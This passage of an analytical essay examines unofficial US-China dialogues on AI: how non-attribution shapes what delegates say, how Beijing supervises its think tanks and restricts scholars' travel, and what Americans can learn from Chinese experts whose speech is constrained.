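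Delegates therefore need a reason not to lie, and a long series of meetings gives them one. The Chatham House Rule keeps the public from learning who said what, but the participants know. Colin Kahl, who led the American delegation, said in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025) that the dialogue with Tsinghua had brought together "consistent teams" over 11 rounds. Someone who misleads the other side in one round has to face the same people in the next. This discourages lying most when listeners can check a claim within a year or two. It does little to make a promise about what China would do in a war more reliable, since the delegates may not know and nobody can test the promise before a war.

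Much of what delegates learn also concerns how the other side thinks, which they have less reason to lie about. Shanahan told DefenseScoop that the two sides had talked past each other on lethal autonomous weapons because they defined them differently. Even the nuclear reassurance had some value of this kind. Beijing has long said publicly that it would never use nuclear weapons first, but the delegates added a reason when they said they were confident of a conventional victory. If they meant it, the Americans learned something about Chinese thinking on the war itself, and even if it was a bluff, they at least learned which argument the Chinese expected to persuade them.

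Delegates can also use talks to design checks that don't rely on trust. In one exercise that the former official described, an AI weapon from one imaginary country accidentally killed a pilot from another. The participants realised that neither government would believe the other's explanation. They then drafted guidelines for testing such weapons and investigating accidents. A government that shared the results of such an investigation would give others evidence besides its own statements.

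Non-attribution makes speaking less risky, so people say more, but it also gives outsiders less reason to believe them. Its supporters seldom mention this trade-off.

Edelman argues that Track 2 lets governments take up ideas without losing face. In his interview with Brookings, he said that it lets people explore "not policies, but ideas" while governments keep "total deniability" about the outcome. Because the experts' ideas aren't official offers, officials can use some of them or walk away without the embarrassment a formal rejection would cause. Drawing on his experience in government, he added that officials rarely have time to develop such ideas themselves.

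Edelman compared this with a United Nations group of governmental experts on cybersecurity that he took part in for years. The comparison is imperfect because governments choose the experts for those groups and so have less room to disown the result.

Deniability is also weaker on the Chinese side of Track 2. Participants in such talks can generally "speak with authority on their government's position", according to The Express Tribune's version of the story on the nuclear talks. If the Americans assume that a Chinese delegate has official approval for what she says, Beijing can't convincingly claim later that she was speaking only for herself. If she was, the Americans may waste months pursuing an offer that Beijing never made.

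Saving face depends more on what governments have to say publicly than on what diplomats privately believe. Both governments can know where an idea came from and still be glad that neither has to admit it. According to Sarah Beran, American officials used Track 2 to float ideas for resuming military talks. They evidently valued this deniability, but they still needed a formal channel to reach an agreement.

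### What organisers publish

In January 2020 the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, sent a delegation to China for two roundtables on AI in Beijing and one in Shanghai, all under the Chatham House Rule. The council's *Smart partnerships series* summarises the discussions without naming participants, but quotes individuals at length. One Chinese participant admitted that China had been "far behind" in human talent. Another suggested that the two countries jointly protect the core infrastructure of the internet. A third thought that arms control was a better model for cooperation than civilian regulation, because armed forces were already using AI.

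An unattributed summary like this gives outsiders the ideas discussed, including some that would never make it into a joint statement. But the American hosts chose what to include, and readers can't tell whether "one Chinese participant" is a military adviser or a recent PhD graduate. The Atlantic Council says the speakers at the first Beijing roundtable came from think tanks linked to national security and the government. That detail helps readers a little, but it also comes fairly close to revealing an affiliation.

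Small meetings make real anonymity difficult. Thornton and Sparkman attributed opinions only to "Chinese participants" or "American participants", but they printed a list of all 20 people who took part, four of them from institutions in China. They reported that Chinese participants worried that others would exclude their country from new arrangements for governing AI. Only one of the four, Xiao Qian, works at the centre that runs the AI series with Brookings, so a reader may well guess, quite possibly wrongly, that she raised the point.

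With an agreed text, such as the National Committee's, delegates share responsibility for the whole, so none has to answer alone for a particular line. Some organisers combine an agreed text with an unattributed summary. In 2025 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, met Chinese experts to discuss "fail-safe" reviews, in which a country examines its own safeguards against the accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. NTI (2026) summarises the discussion in general terms and then lists what "participants agreed", starting with the uncontroversial point that the security environment had got worse since the year before.

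Each side can instead write its own paper, as Brookings and Tsinghua did with their glossaries of AI terms. Neither has to sign the other's words, and readers can see where the two versions differ. Shanahan said that the delegates grasped their differences only once both sides had "put things down in print". This form is probably the most useful to outsiders, because each text is dated and attributed to one side, but it doesn't resolve the disagreements.

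Delegates have the most freedom when participants disclose nothing about a meeting, but this also leaves everyone else with the least information. Official language can be almost as uninformative. Global Times described the exchanges at the Track 1.5 dialogue of August 2026 as "candid, in-depth and constructive", the same three adjectives it used for those of June 2024.

### The cost to outsiders

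Outsiders have no way to check Sacks's claim that the summer's meetings were frank, though it may be true. She told NPR that she had heard "a sense of shared vulnerability" about AI, but she could hardly have said publicly which Chinese participants expressed it or whether anyone in Beijing listens to them.

The same problem affects claims of influence. To show that an idea passed from an unofficial meeting into official policy, a historian would want to know who raised it and when, which official heard about it, and what that official did next. Participants who keep to the Chatham House Rule can't say who raised the idea. Debriefs are private, and informal conversations may leave no record.

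The remaining evidence that the talks influenced the two governments comes from people with a stake in the answer. At the Brookings event in January 2025, Kahl said that human control of nuclear launch decisions was one of the areas of agreement from the dialogue with Tsinghua. He was proud that Biden and Xi had endorsed the principle in Lima two months before, but he didn't say that the talks had caused the endorsement. Andrew Forrest, whose Minderoo Foundation pays for the dialogue, went further and credited the progress to the publication of a common glossary. The glossary came out in August 2024, three months before Lima, so the timing is consistent with his claim, but officials could also have reached the principle by themselves.

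The anonymous former official in DefenseScoop made a larger claim, that AI probably wouldn't have been on the agenda when Biden and Xi met in 2023 if Track 2 talks hadn't first made officials on both sides comfortable with the subject. He may well know, since he says he talks to his old colleagues. But because he is unnamed, outsiders can't ask those colleagues whether they remember it the same way. Officials who took an idea from a Track 2 meeting also have little reason to confirm it, because not having to name the source was part of the idea's appeal.

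## How Beijing controls its think tanks

A promise not to name speakers protects a Chinese delegate from press attention but not from her employer, which is usually part of the state. In *Whispering Advice, Roaring Praises*, a report for the Berlin research institute MERICS, Grünberg and Stec (2024) describe most Chinese think tanks as public bodies inside ministries, Party organs or public universities. Even private ones work under political supervision.

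The current policy dates from January 2015, when the Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued "Opinions" on building new think tanks "with Chinese characteristics". In *Chinese Think Tanks in the Xi Jinping Era*, a study for the New Delhi think tank CSEP, Jargad (2025) explains that such opinions are not laws, but that ministries and local governments turn them into detailed rules. She thinks the leadership was trying to resolve two dilemmas: it needs experts but distrusts independent ones, and it wants more Chinese voices abroad but wants them all to give the same message.

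The text is available in English as DigiChina's *CCP General Office and State Council General Office Opinions* (2015). It lists "Party management of think tanks" among its basic principles, but also encourages scholars to argue with one another and make bold proposals. It combines the two as "research without forbidden zones, and propaganda with discipline". In practice, a scholar may make criticisms in an internal report that she should not repeat to a foreigner. The discipline applies to Track 2, because the Opinions make public diplomacy one of a think tank's functions. Grünberg and Stec conclude that what Chinese scholars tell foreigners, including in Track 1.5 and Track 2 meetings, has to match official talking points.

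### Three grades of closeness

A Chinese directory listed 1,928 active think tanks in 2022. Grünberg and Stec's study and Jargad's both take their figure from this directory, so the newer study doesn't independently confirm it. Jargad also cites a University of Pennsylvania index that listed 429 Chinese think tanks in 2012 and 1,413 in 2020. The number has clearly grown, though the two sources may not cover the same kinds of organizations.

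Grünberg and Stec sort the institutes into three grades by their formal ties to the party-state:

- Official think tanks are units of central or local government or of the Party. Party secretaries with a bureaucratic rank run them. They have the most direct influence on policy and the least freedom.
- Semi-official think tanks belong to public organisations such as universities. They have more say over their research, but the parent institution oversees them.
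- Civil think tanks have no public parent and must register with the Ministry of Civil Affairs. They have the least direct influence and often lack access to government data.

Other scholars classify think tanks differently. According to Jargad, the political scientist Zhu Xufeng counts university-run institutes as civilian but excludes research offices inside government agencies, because they can't choose what to study. Wu (2025), in *Think Tanks in China's Foreign Policymaking*, a brief from Singapore's East Asian Institute, attaches less importance to legal form. He argues that many foreign policy institutes that look academic or non-governmental are "white gloves", or fronts for the party-state. He describes them as having "guided autonomy", meaning that they can propose specific policies but the Party's Central Office of Foreign Affairs supervises the whole system of advice.

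Wu's point is a good reason not to treat private registration as proof of independence. But the grades still matter to an American organiser, because they show who can veto a meeting, discipline a delegate or close the institute.

### The institutes that matter for AI

| Institute | Body above it | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR) | Ministry of State Security, by most outside accounts | Official |
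| China Institute of International Studies (CIIS) | Ministry of Foreign Affairs | Official |
| Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS) | State Council | Official or semi-official |
| Shanghai Institutes for International Studies (SIIS) | Shanghai's city government | Semi-official |
| Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) | Tsinghua University | Semi-official |
| Center for China and Globalization (CCG) | No public parent | Civil, but disputed |
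| Concordia AI | No known public parent | Civil |
| China AI Safety and Development Association | A network that includes state institutions | Unclear |

Jargad writes that CICIR is "widely considered" to be under the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's main civilian intelligence service. China Leadership Monitor calls the institute "MSS-affiliated", and the Hoover Institution's *Think Tanks*, a chapter on Chinese influence in the United States, mentions "links" to the ministry. Grünberg and Stec's list of leading institutes places CICIR inside a party-state organ without saying which one, though it names the ministries that oversee several others. These accounts agree, but all of them were written by outsiders. An American delegate would be sensible to assume that intelligence officers will read what he tells CICIR.

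The Foreign Ministry directly administers CIIS and chooses its leaders from among former ambassadors, according to Grünberg and Stec. Its eight research departments partly mirror the ministry's regional divisions, and much of its work is never published.

CASS is harder to classify. Grünberg and Stec call it semi-official in their main text and a party-state organ in their annex. It is a ministry-level body with more than 4,200 staff, and its size and academic character give its researchers more freedom than most. Jargad lists SIIS once among public institutions founded by government and once among university institutes. The first fits better, because SIIS answers to the city of Shanghai. The MERICS annex lists the separate Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences as a party-state organ.

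CISS, the Chinese half of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, is semi-official by the MERICS definition because it belongs to a public university, but would be civilian under Zhu's scheme. Its members have closer ties to the state than either label suggests. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, was its founding chair, and Zhou Bo, one of its senior fellows, is a retired senior colonel in the People's Liberation Army. Former officials are common in Track 2 on both sides, so their presence doesn't show that a ministry directs the centre, but it does mean that the centre's members know whom to contact in government.

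The sharpest dispute is over CCG, which says it is independent and funded by donations and grants from companies. Grünberg and Stec doubt its independence because of its founder, Wang Huiyao. CCG says he sat until 2021 on the council of an association of returned overseas scholars. That association operates under the guidance of the United Front Work Department, the Party organ that cultivates people outside the Party. According to the Hoover chapter, Senator Marco Rubio publicly asked in May 2018 why an American host had not publicised a similar post that Wang held. CCG responded to the MERICS report that it is a non-governmental and non-party body. The evidence shows that Wang had ties to the United Front system, but not that the department directs CCG's work, and Grünberg and Stec call the institutional links only "possible". They also put the Grandview Institution, which co-organised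 the Beijing dialogue on nuclear stability and AI, in the civil grade.

Concordia AI, a Beijing group that works on AI safety, describes itself as a social enterprise. By that description it is a civil institute, with no parent university or ministry to give it orders, but it still has to obey the laws on data, espionage and travel. The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in 2025 as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, is a network that doesn't fit neatly into any of the grades. Its members include Tsinghua and a research academy under the industry ministry, so foreigners who deal with it are dealing largely with state institutions.

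### Ownership, appointments and party committees

An institute's owner can usually choose its head. Officials also move between think tanks and government, which gives directors reason to stay on good terms with the people who decide their next posting. Yin Hejun, for example, went from deputy Party secretary of the Chinese Academy of Sciences to minister of science and technology. Retired officials often join think tanks and bring their contacts.

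The authorities can quickly replace both a think tank's leader and its owner, as the recent history of the China Center for International Economic Exchanges (CCIEE) shows. Zeng Peiyan, a former vice premier, founded the centre in 2009. It took no money from the state budget and funded its research from 500 million yuan in members' fees, according to Sing Tao Headline's *「超级智库」的前世今生* (2026). However, the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, supervised it. In May 2025 investigators opened a corruption case against Zeng's successor, Bi Jingquan, and in December the Party expelled him and he lost his post, according to Segye Ilbo's *中 반부패, 싱크탱크까지 확장* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post.

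In January 2026 the centre moved from the planning agency to CASS, a change that officials described as part of a wider reform of think tanks, according to Caixin Global's *China Moves Powerful Think Tank Under State Academy Amid Reform Push* (2026). A CASS official became the centre's Party secretary, and the academy's leaders promised to strengthen its political work and discipline. The change began with a corruption case, not a dispute over opinions. But it put an institute that had advertised its independence under an academy that Sing Tao Headline calls an ideological stronghold.

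Beijing exerts control through Party committees inside institutions. At Renmin University in Beijing, the committee supervises the Chongyang Institute for Financial Studies, which is largely privately funded. Grünberg and Stec think the committee probably has little effect on daily management or research topics, but it can veto an activity or start disciplinary proceedings. Universities may have tightened this kind of supervision since then. In January 2024, Radio Free Asia reported that they were merging their presidents' offices with their Party committees, a change scholars debated in ChinaFile's *What Will Newly Increased Party Control Mean for China’s Universities?* (2024). Every university already had a Party committee, but the Party had not directly run the administrative offices before.

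In March 2019, Tsinghua disciplined Xu Zhangrun, a law professor who had written essays attacking Xi's policies. The university barred him from teaching, relieved him of his academic duties and put him under investigation, according to ChinaFile's *What Does the Punishment of a Prominent Scholar Mean for Intellectual Freedom* (2019). Jargad adds that the authorities have kept him under close surveillance and incommunicado since 2020. Xu had no part in the AI talks, but the CISS scholars who meet with Brookings work for the same university.

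### Licences and the closure of Unirule

Under rules introduced in 2017, a think tank without a public parent, known as a civil think tank, must register with the Ministry of Civil Affairs and have a sponsor, which is either a federation of social scientists or a government department that deals with its subject. According to Grünberg and Stec, the sponsor reviews the think tank's ideological work, Party building, personnel, seminars and foreign exchanges, among other things. If the sponsor withdraws, the think tank can lose its registration. Sponsors have good reason to be cautious about a think tank's foreign contacts because they have to answer for them.

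The Unirule Institute of Economics is the best-known institute to have lost its legal status. Five economists founded it in Beijing in 1993 to argue for market reforms, and international rankings regularly listed it as influential. In January 2017 the authorities shut its website and social media accounts during a wider campaign against liberal academics, as Taipei Times (2017) reported. In 2019 the civil affairs bureau banned it as "unregistered and unauthorised". Because the stated reason was administrative, no official had to prove that Unirule's economics was wrong or dangerous. Grünberg and Stec doubt that Unirule had much effect on national policy, because it opposed so much of that policy. Its closure mattered more as a warning to other private institutes.

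Good connections don't guarantee a think tank's survival either. Gao Yichen, a former vice-minister of State Security, founded the private Taihe Institute, which advised the government on foreign policy and economic development. It closed in September 2025, three months after investigators opened a case against him, according to Segye Ilbo. The Party expelled him for corruption and other offences in January 2026, as Cui (2026) reported in *Former security official expelled from Party for serious violations*. Taihe was formally a civil institute, so an American checking its registration would have learned little about its founder's link to State Security.

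Some interventions come without an explanation. In July 2025 the website of a Beijing institute that studies religion and the state became inaccessible. The reasons were unclear, according to *The website of the Pu-Shi Institute for Social Sciences* (Gao, 2025), a report by the Christian advocacy group ChinaAid.

### Money, status and leaders' comments

Beijing also controls its think tanks through rewards. The 2015 Opinions called for 50 to 100 national "high-end" think tanks, whose reports can go to the top leadership. The authorities had chosen 29 by the time of the MERICS report. Grünberg and Stec write that all of them are official institutes, public universities or university affiliates. Jargad, drawing on a 2023 study by Yang and colleagues, counts nine bodies directly under the central authorities, 17 specialised institutes, one institute that belongs to a state-owned company and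 two non-governmental ones.

The disagreement is smaller than it looks. Grünberg and Stec's list gives no type for two institutes, which are probably the two that Jargad counts as non-governmental. One of them is CCIEE, the centre that a former vice premier founded and the planning agency supervised.

The leadership put the Party's Propaganda Department in charge of the scheme rather than the Central Policy Research Office, which Jargad takes as a sign of how much the leadership cares about a unified message. CICIR, CIIS and CASS are on the list, but CISS and SIIS are not. Scholars who take part in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue therefore can't count on the scheme to reach the leadership, though they may have other routes.

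Most institutes depend on government money, directly or through research projects. Private institutes also seek official contracts, according to Jargad. The Opinions encourage donations but tighten audits. They also forbid think tanks to publish commissioned research without permission, or any work that touches on national security or on scientific and commercial secrets unless it is cleared in the same way. Much research on advanced AI could fall into those categories.

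The reward that scholars prize most may be a leader's written comment, called a *pishi*, on one of their internal reports, called *neican*. Officials circulate these reports to readers of a certain rank. Some series go only to members of the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, and others to ministers, provincial chiefs or county officials. A leader may use a *pishi* simply to show approval, but can also use it to order officials to act or to ask the institute for another study, sometimes with funding. Hu Angang, who runs an institute at Tsinghua, is said to have received such approval from Li Keqiang, then the premier, for some of his work explaining United Nations and World Bank reports.

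Institutes compete for these comments because they count as a measure of influence. The comments are also a subtle means of control, since nobody has to forbid a topic if scholars can see which topics the leaders reward. They also give ideas from Track 2 meetings a possible route to a minister. A Chinese scholar told one of the Hoover interviewees that someone writes a report every time an American expert meets a Chinese counterpart. Outsiders see neither the reports nor the comments.

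Civil institutes mostly lack this access and work through professors, business people and the media. CCG staff told Jargad that they collect the views of visiting diplomats and other foreigners and pass them to higher authorities.

### Permission to meet foreigners

In the 2015 Opinions, the leadership promised to simplify the approval of scholars' foreign exchanges and international conferences. But American scholars interviewed in 2018 for the Hoover chapter said the process had become more complicated. The 17 analysts interviewed came from 11 think tanks in Washington and New York. All but one specialised in China, and about half had served in the US government.

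The interviewees reported that Chinese think tanks and universities needed central government approval to host foreigners, and that officials vetted both the topics and the foreign participants. New rules generally limited Chinese scholars to one foreign trip a year. Institutions sometimes held their passports, which made even private travel harder. Talks on subjects such as cyber and nuclear policy continued, but several other long-standing Track 2 dialogues had shrunk or stopped. One analyst had moved a programme for younger American and Chinese strategists out of China. Another had given up on Track 2 because he heard little beyond what he called "the Xi Catechism".

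Tighter approval was probably only one of the causes. One interviewee partly blamed worsening relations between the two countries for a lack of Chinese interest in cooperation. In another case, the Chinese side ended a dialogue it had started, saying it saw no benefit, although the Americans wanted to continue.

The chapter relies on unnamed Americans, who saw the Chinese approval system only from outside, and it doesn't count the dialogues that ended. But Chinese scholars have since made a similar complaint. According to Grünberg and Stec, scholars at a CCG seminar in October 2023 described increasingly restrictive procedures for meeting foreigners and travelling abroad. The scholars also said that pressure to repeat official messages made it harder to persuade foreign audiences. Their testimony strongly supports the Hoover finding because they had more to lose than the Americans by criticising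 the rules.

Beijing can also influence which Americans take part. Most of the Hoover interviewees thought that visas had become more political, and they often received theirs the day before or the morning of departure. Only one had been refused. Several said that they softened their tone, but not the substance of what they said, to protect their access. Some also reported that Fu Ying preferred to work with Americans who were sympathetic to Chinese positions and kept critics out of her projects.

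### What has changed since 2018

The pandemic interrupted most in-person meetings, which resumed once China lifted its travel restrictions. By the time of the MERICS report, CCG, CICIR, CIIS and CASS were again sending scholars to Brussels. Talks with Americans also recovered, including AI dialogues in Shanghai and Beijing in the summer of 2026. The approval system evidently doesn't prevent meetings that Beijing wants, and its main effect is to let officials decide which meetings take place.

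Legal risks have grown since a revised Counter-Espionage Law took effect in July 2023. The law extended the definition of espionage to documents and data that bear on national security. Grünberg and Stec criticise its harsh penalties and loose definitions, which leave researchers unsure what they may safely collect. This uncertainty complicates talks on AI safety, where a useful answer might describe how a company tests its models or protects them from theft.

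In June 2026 Chinese authorities detained Min Zin, an American citizen who heads a think tank on Myanmar, when he flew into Yunnan province at an academic institution's invitation. The Foreign Ministry accused him of espionage, according to Human Rights Watch's *Research is Not a Crime* (2026). His institute had regular contact with Chinese academics, and he had visited China several times without trouble, according to Joshua Kurlantzick's Council on Foreign Relations article *中国诱使一位美国学者参加会议随后将其逮捕* (2026). Kurlantzick thinks the real reason for the detention was almost certainly Min Zin's past activism and his institute's research on Beijing's support for Myanmar's military government. The case had nothing to do with AI, but it gives foreign guests less reason to assume that an invitation from a Chinese institution protects them.

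China has also restricted travel by the people who build its AI. For years, university researchers in sensitive fields have needed permission to go abroad. In 2026 the government extended such limits to leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026) reports that by September some executives' spouses and children also needed approval, even for short trips.

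Separate rules on leaving the country took effect on 15 September. They mainly affect officials, Party cadres and employees of state companies, but they also allow exit bans on people whose breaches of export or technology controls might endanger industrial security (Newsbeast, *Νέοι περιορισμοί της Κίνας στα ταξίδια στο εξωτερικό*, 2026). The rules will probably make it harder for organisers of Track 2 talks to bring Chinese engineers to a meeting in Geneva or Singapore. Policy scholars can take the engineers' place in a discussion of red lines, but they may not know how a company's models behave in testing. Organisers can meet the engineers in China instead, but the authorities have more say there over the guests and the agenda.

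### Where control stops

Beijing controls some institutes and subjects more tightly than others. Grünberg and Stec estimate that hundreds of smaller institutes still work fairly freely on technical or narrow questions. Technical work on AI safety, such as how to detect abnormal behaviour in a model, might benefit from this tolerance. But the travel rules show that Beijing treats the people who do such work as strategic assets.

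Official status doesn't rule out criticism. When Hu Jintao led China before Xi, Ge Yanfeng, a researcher at the State Council's Development Research Center, publicly called the national healthcare reform unsuccessful. He continued to take part in the Politburo's study sessions. Jargad found that scholars under Xi more often criticise policy indirectly, by using the Party's official phrases to propose reforms.

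Some Chinese scholars have publicly departed from the official line on Russia's war in Ukraine. Beijing has given Moscow political support, yet Feng Yujun, a Russia specialist at Fudan University in Shanghai, consistently criticised the invasion and urged China to keep its distance from Russia. Zhou Bo of CISS departed from the line more gently. In the Financial Times and the South China Morning Post, he argued that China was restraining Russia from using nuclear weapons and presented China's position as non-aligned. Grünberg and Stec knew of no punishment for either man when they wrote in 2024.

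Xu Zhangrun's case at Tsinghua ended very differently. He had attacked Xi and the Party's domestic policies, whereas Feng criticised a foreign government. Unirule had also challenged how the Party ran China. These few cases suggest that dissent about another country is safer than dissent about the leadership, but they don't show where the boundary lies for AI, which is both a foreign and a domestic policy issue. The lack of punishment also doesn't prove that Feng and Zhou spoke without permission. Grünberg and Stec point out that Beijing may tolerate or even encourage a critic because foreigners find him more believable.

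## What can be learned from scholars who are not free to speak

Officials may choose a Chinese delegate, approve her travel and read a report on what she said. An American who knows this may wonder why he should listen to her. The sceptic's argument goes as follows:

1. Chinese participants may not depart from the official line.
2. So they only repeat it.
3. So the meetings teach Americans nothing, and they spread Beijing's message.

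Nadège Rolland, a former adviser on China to the French defence ministry, describes the think tanks of authoritarian states as propaganda tools in *Commanding Ideas* (2020). The messengers may differ, she writes, but "the messages are the same". The disguise matters, in her view, because a parliamentary aide who would discount a claim from an ambassador may copy it into a memo if it comes from a scholar. Some Americans have reached the same conclusion through experience, including an analyst who gave up on Track 2 after hearing too much of the "Xi Catechism".

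Chinese scholars largely follow the official line, especially when they speak to foreigners. But Grünberg and Stec note that they don't have to recite official talking points word for word, and usually promote broader narratives that fit them. On a new subject, there may also be no detailed line to recite. In May 2026 neither government had published a definition of an AI incident, so a Chinese scholar asked for one had to improvise or decline to answer.

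### Do the experts only repeat the line?

Sabine Mokry, a political scientist at the University of Hamburg, tested how much Chinese experts influence foreign policy in *Do China's Foreign Policy Experts Matter?* (2025). Mokry concludes that their influence depends on how close they are to the state and how strongly the state signals that it wants advice.

She set out her method in her dissertation, *The construction of China's national interest* (2023). She scored closeness by formal ties, such as a ministry that oversees the institute, state grants or a seat on an advisory group, and by contact with policymakers, such as briefings for the Politburo. She used regulations, research funding and leaders' speeches to judge the demand for advice. She then coded 97 official foreign policy statements to find changes in what the government said it wanted, and looked for the same changes in 608 articles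 by 20 university scholars and about 1,900 articles and reports from nine think tanks.

Mokry credited an expert with influence only if the idea appeared in the expert's work first and a close reading connected the two texts. For example, she rejected an article on Australian diplomacy because it mentioned the idea only in a footnote about an Australian white paper. Her 2025 book applies the same approach to 150 statements and 4,000 expert publications, according to the Columbia-Harvard China and the World Program's *Chinese Scholars and Think Tanks' Constructions of China's National Interest* (2025).

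Expert views only partly matched official ones. University scholars mostly discussed the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure programme, in the government's own terms. But Mokry found no trace in their articles of some other official themes, including the government's growing wish to change how the global economy and the internet are governed. Scholars who were only repeating the official line would presumably have included those themes too.

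For the think tanks, Mokry counted 85 instances of influence:

| | State open to advice | State less open to advice |
|---|---|---|
| Institutes close to the state | 22% | 23% |
| Institutes distant from the state | 35% | 19% |

When the state was open to advice, the distant institutes did best, although she had expected the close ones to. Her main example is the reform of global economic governance. The Shanghai Institutes for International Studies and a similar institute in Guangdong answer to local governments and have few formal ties to the central government. After Beijing called for more advice from think tanks in 2015, their analysts explained what was wrong with the existing economic system and how China might help reform it. From 2016, senior officials increasingly emphasised the subject.

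Mokry's example of a scholar close to the state is Wang Yiwei, the Renmin University professor who described how Track 1.5 proposals reach decision-makers. In 2016, China's leadership began to tighten ideological control over universities and showed less interest in scholars' advice. That year Wang argued that China should build influence as the United States had, by offering widely usable solutions to international problems. From 2021, Xi launched "global initiatives" on development, security and civilisation. According to Mokry, Wang's connections helped his ideas reach decision-makers when they had little interest in scholars' advice.

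Other people could have given Xi the same idea during those five years, though. Mokry acknowledges that matching texts don't prove influence, and that experts can have influence without leaving any trace in a text. Some of her connections are loose. For example, she counts a 2015 article on the US-Japan alliance among the influences on China's rethinking of its own partnerships two years later. The close institutes also wrote more than four-fifths of the think tank texts in her sample, so either the distant ones were remarkably effective or her test was too easy to pass.

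Her study is also limited to what experts write in Chinese for readers at home. She left out their English-language articles, partly because her earlier research had found that the two can differ substantially. A scholar who proposes new ideas at home may still keep to the official position abroad. Her results are therefore better evidence that Chinese participants in Track 2 talks have ideas, and sometimes an audience for them, than that they will share those ideas with foreigners.

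### Three readings of a dissenting voice

Sometimes a Chinese scholar does contradict the official line in front of foreigners. Grünberg and Stec suggest three ways to interpret this:

- **Scholarly courage.** The scholar says what he thinks, perhaps at some personal risk.
- **Useful contrarianism.** Beijing tolerates him because his dissent is convenient. Europeans who read Chinese criticism of Russia, for instance, may hope to draw China away from Moscow and offer concessions to do so.
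- **Designated contrarianism.** The party-state has given him the part, so that he gains credibility by criticising it on small points.

Grünberg and Stec advise asking whom a dissenting scholar is addressing, because dissent in a foreign language or a foreign newspaper is more likely to be curated. By this test, Zhou Bo's articles on Ukraine in the Financial Times deserve more suspicion than Feng Yujun's criticism of the invasion, some of which he published in Chinese on WeChat. But they also warn that Beijing can stage dissent in Chinese, and that a reader should be wary if it always comes from the same author. Feng has been consistent for years, but so would a sincere critic, so the test can't show whether his dissent is staged.

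Foreign listeners can learn something from a Chinese scholar whether he speaks out of courage, with Beijing's tolerance or on its instructions. If he is being courageous, they learn that his argument exists inside China, though officials may not share it. If Beijing merely tolerates him, it evidently doesn't mind foreigners hearing his view. If Beijing has assigned him the view, it wants foreigners to believe it. Grünberg and Stec also think that the Center for China and Globalization helps Beijing test foreign reactions to policy ideas without committing itself. An American who recognises such a test learns which ideas Beijing is considering.

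### A worked example

The claim that the meetings teach nothing confuses a speaker's freedom with the information in her words. Suppose an American wants to know whether Beijing would accept a system of warnings about AI incidents. Before the meeting he puts the chance at 40 per cent. A Chinese scholar then speaks in favour of such warnings. How far he should change his mind depends on when she would have said it. (All the figures are invented.)

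| The scholar | Chance she favours warnings if Beijing would accept them | Chance she favours them if it would not | His new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| May favour them mostly when officials do | 70% | 35% | 57% |
| Speaks only for herself | 50% | 45% | 43% |
| Has orders to favour them in either case | 100% | 100% | 40% |

A listener starts with odds of 40 to 60 that Beijing would accept warnings. A scholar who needs permission to speak is twice as likely to favour warnings if Beijing would accept them as if it would not. If she favours them, his odds should rise to 80 to 60, or 57 per cent. If she avoids the subject or objects to it, his estimate should fall to about 24 per cent.

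The free scholar may be wiser and more honest, but her opinion depends little on what officials think, so it barely changes the estimate of their views. The scholar under orders, the only one of the three who fits the sceptic's description, doesn't change the estimate at all. Her case is an extreme form of the "cheap talk" problem with unattributed remarks.

In practice, the American may not know what kind of scholar he is listening to. If he thinks she is equally likely to need permission or to be under orders, her words should raise his estimate only to about 46 per cent. Learning more about her constraints can therefore be as useful to him as hearing her opinion.

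Scholars who need permission to speak can be better guides to official thinking, but they are the least likely to propose something no official has considered. Edelman's case for Track 2 is that experts can develop ideas officials have no time for, and that requires scholars with more freedom. An organiser who wants both new ideas and insight into official thinking should invite both kinds of scholar and expect different things from them.

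### Chinese expert opinion in May 2026

Around the time of Trump's visit to Beijing, Chinese experts published several essays on AI talks. A newsletter article, *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, summarises four sets of views from 11 to 14 May. The experts it cites all favoured talks but disagreed about how much to attempt and whom to include.

In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao Qian of CISS, the Tsinghua centre that works with Brookings, worries that one government could mistake the other's malfunctioning system for an attack and have little time to check. She doubts that the two countries can agree on a sweeping framework. She proposes starting small, with exchanges on safety testing, exercises on system failures, talks on terminology, and a way to communicate about AI incidents, especially when nobody is sure who caused them.

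Her colleague Sun Chenghao was more ambitious. He wanted to extend the Lima commitment on nuclear weapons to Britain, France and Russia, bring it to the United Nations, and add detailed rules for assessing and controlling risks. He thought that a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems was unrealistic and that the two countries would have to agree on red lines instead. He also wanted to discuss jobs, climate change and public health.

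Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai made it a condition that exchanges on testing and incident reports be reciprocal, and said China would not accept being "folded passively" into frameworks that Washington alone had defined. She also objected to using AI security as a reason to restrict open-source models or the movement of researchers. She thought a few technological powers should not govern AI as a closed club. Researchers from CICIR, the institute that most outsiders link to the Ministry of State Security, instead stressed that only China and the United States had the resources and convening power to lead the world towards a working system.

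Four other researchers at Cai's centre published a longer analysis, Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026). It proposes bilateral talks for crises and miscalculation and multilateral talks for broader governance. It distinguishes three American camps: hawks who want to combine any talks with maximum pressure, moderates who want to manage shared risks, and realists who see the present calm as a chance for both sides to build strength. It lists no political obstacles on the Chinese side, only divisions in American politics, a hardline consensus on China and disagreements between American agencies.

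These views differ enough that the scholars are unlikely to be following a single script. Even two colleagues at CISS disagreed about how broad the talks should be, and the disagreement over smaller countries concerns a real choice for Beijing. But the scholars seem less free to choose what they criticise. None of the four views, as summarised in the newsletter, criticises Chinese policy.

These experts' general enthusiasm for talks reveals little, because they were writing in the week of a summit that Beijing wanted to go well. Chinese commentary later became more suspicious. In June, People's Daily Online's *AI for good* (2026) quoted experts in favour of cooperation but also accused American institutions and companies of smearing China's AI industry. Before the September summit, Asia Times reported that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington had asked for AI talks because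 it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand.

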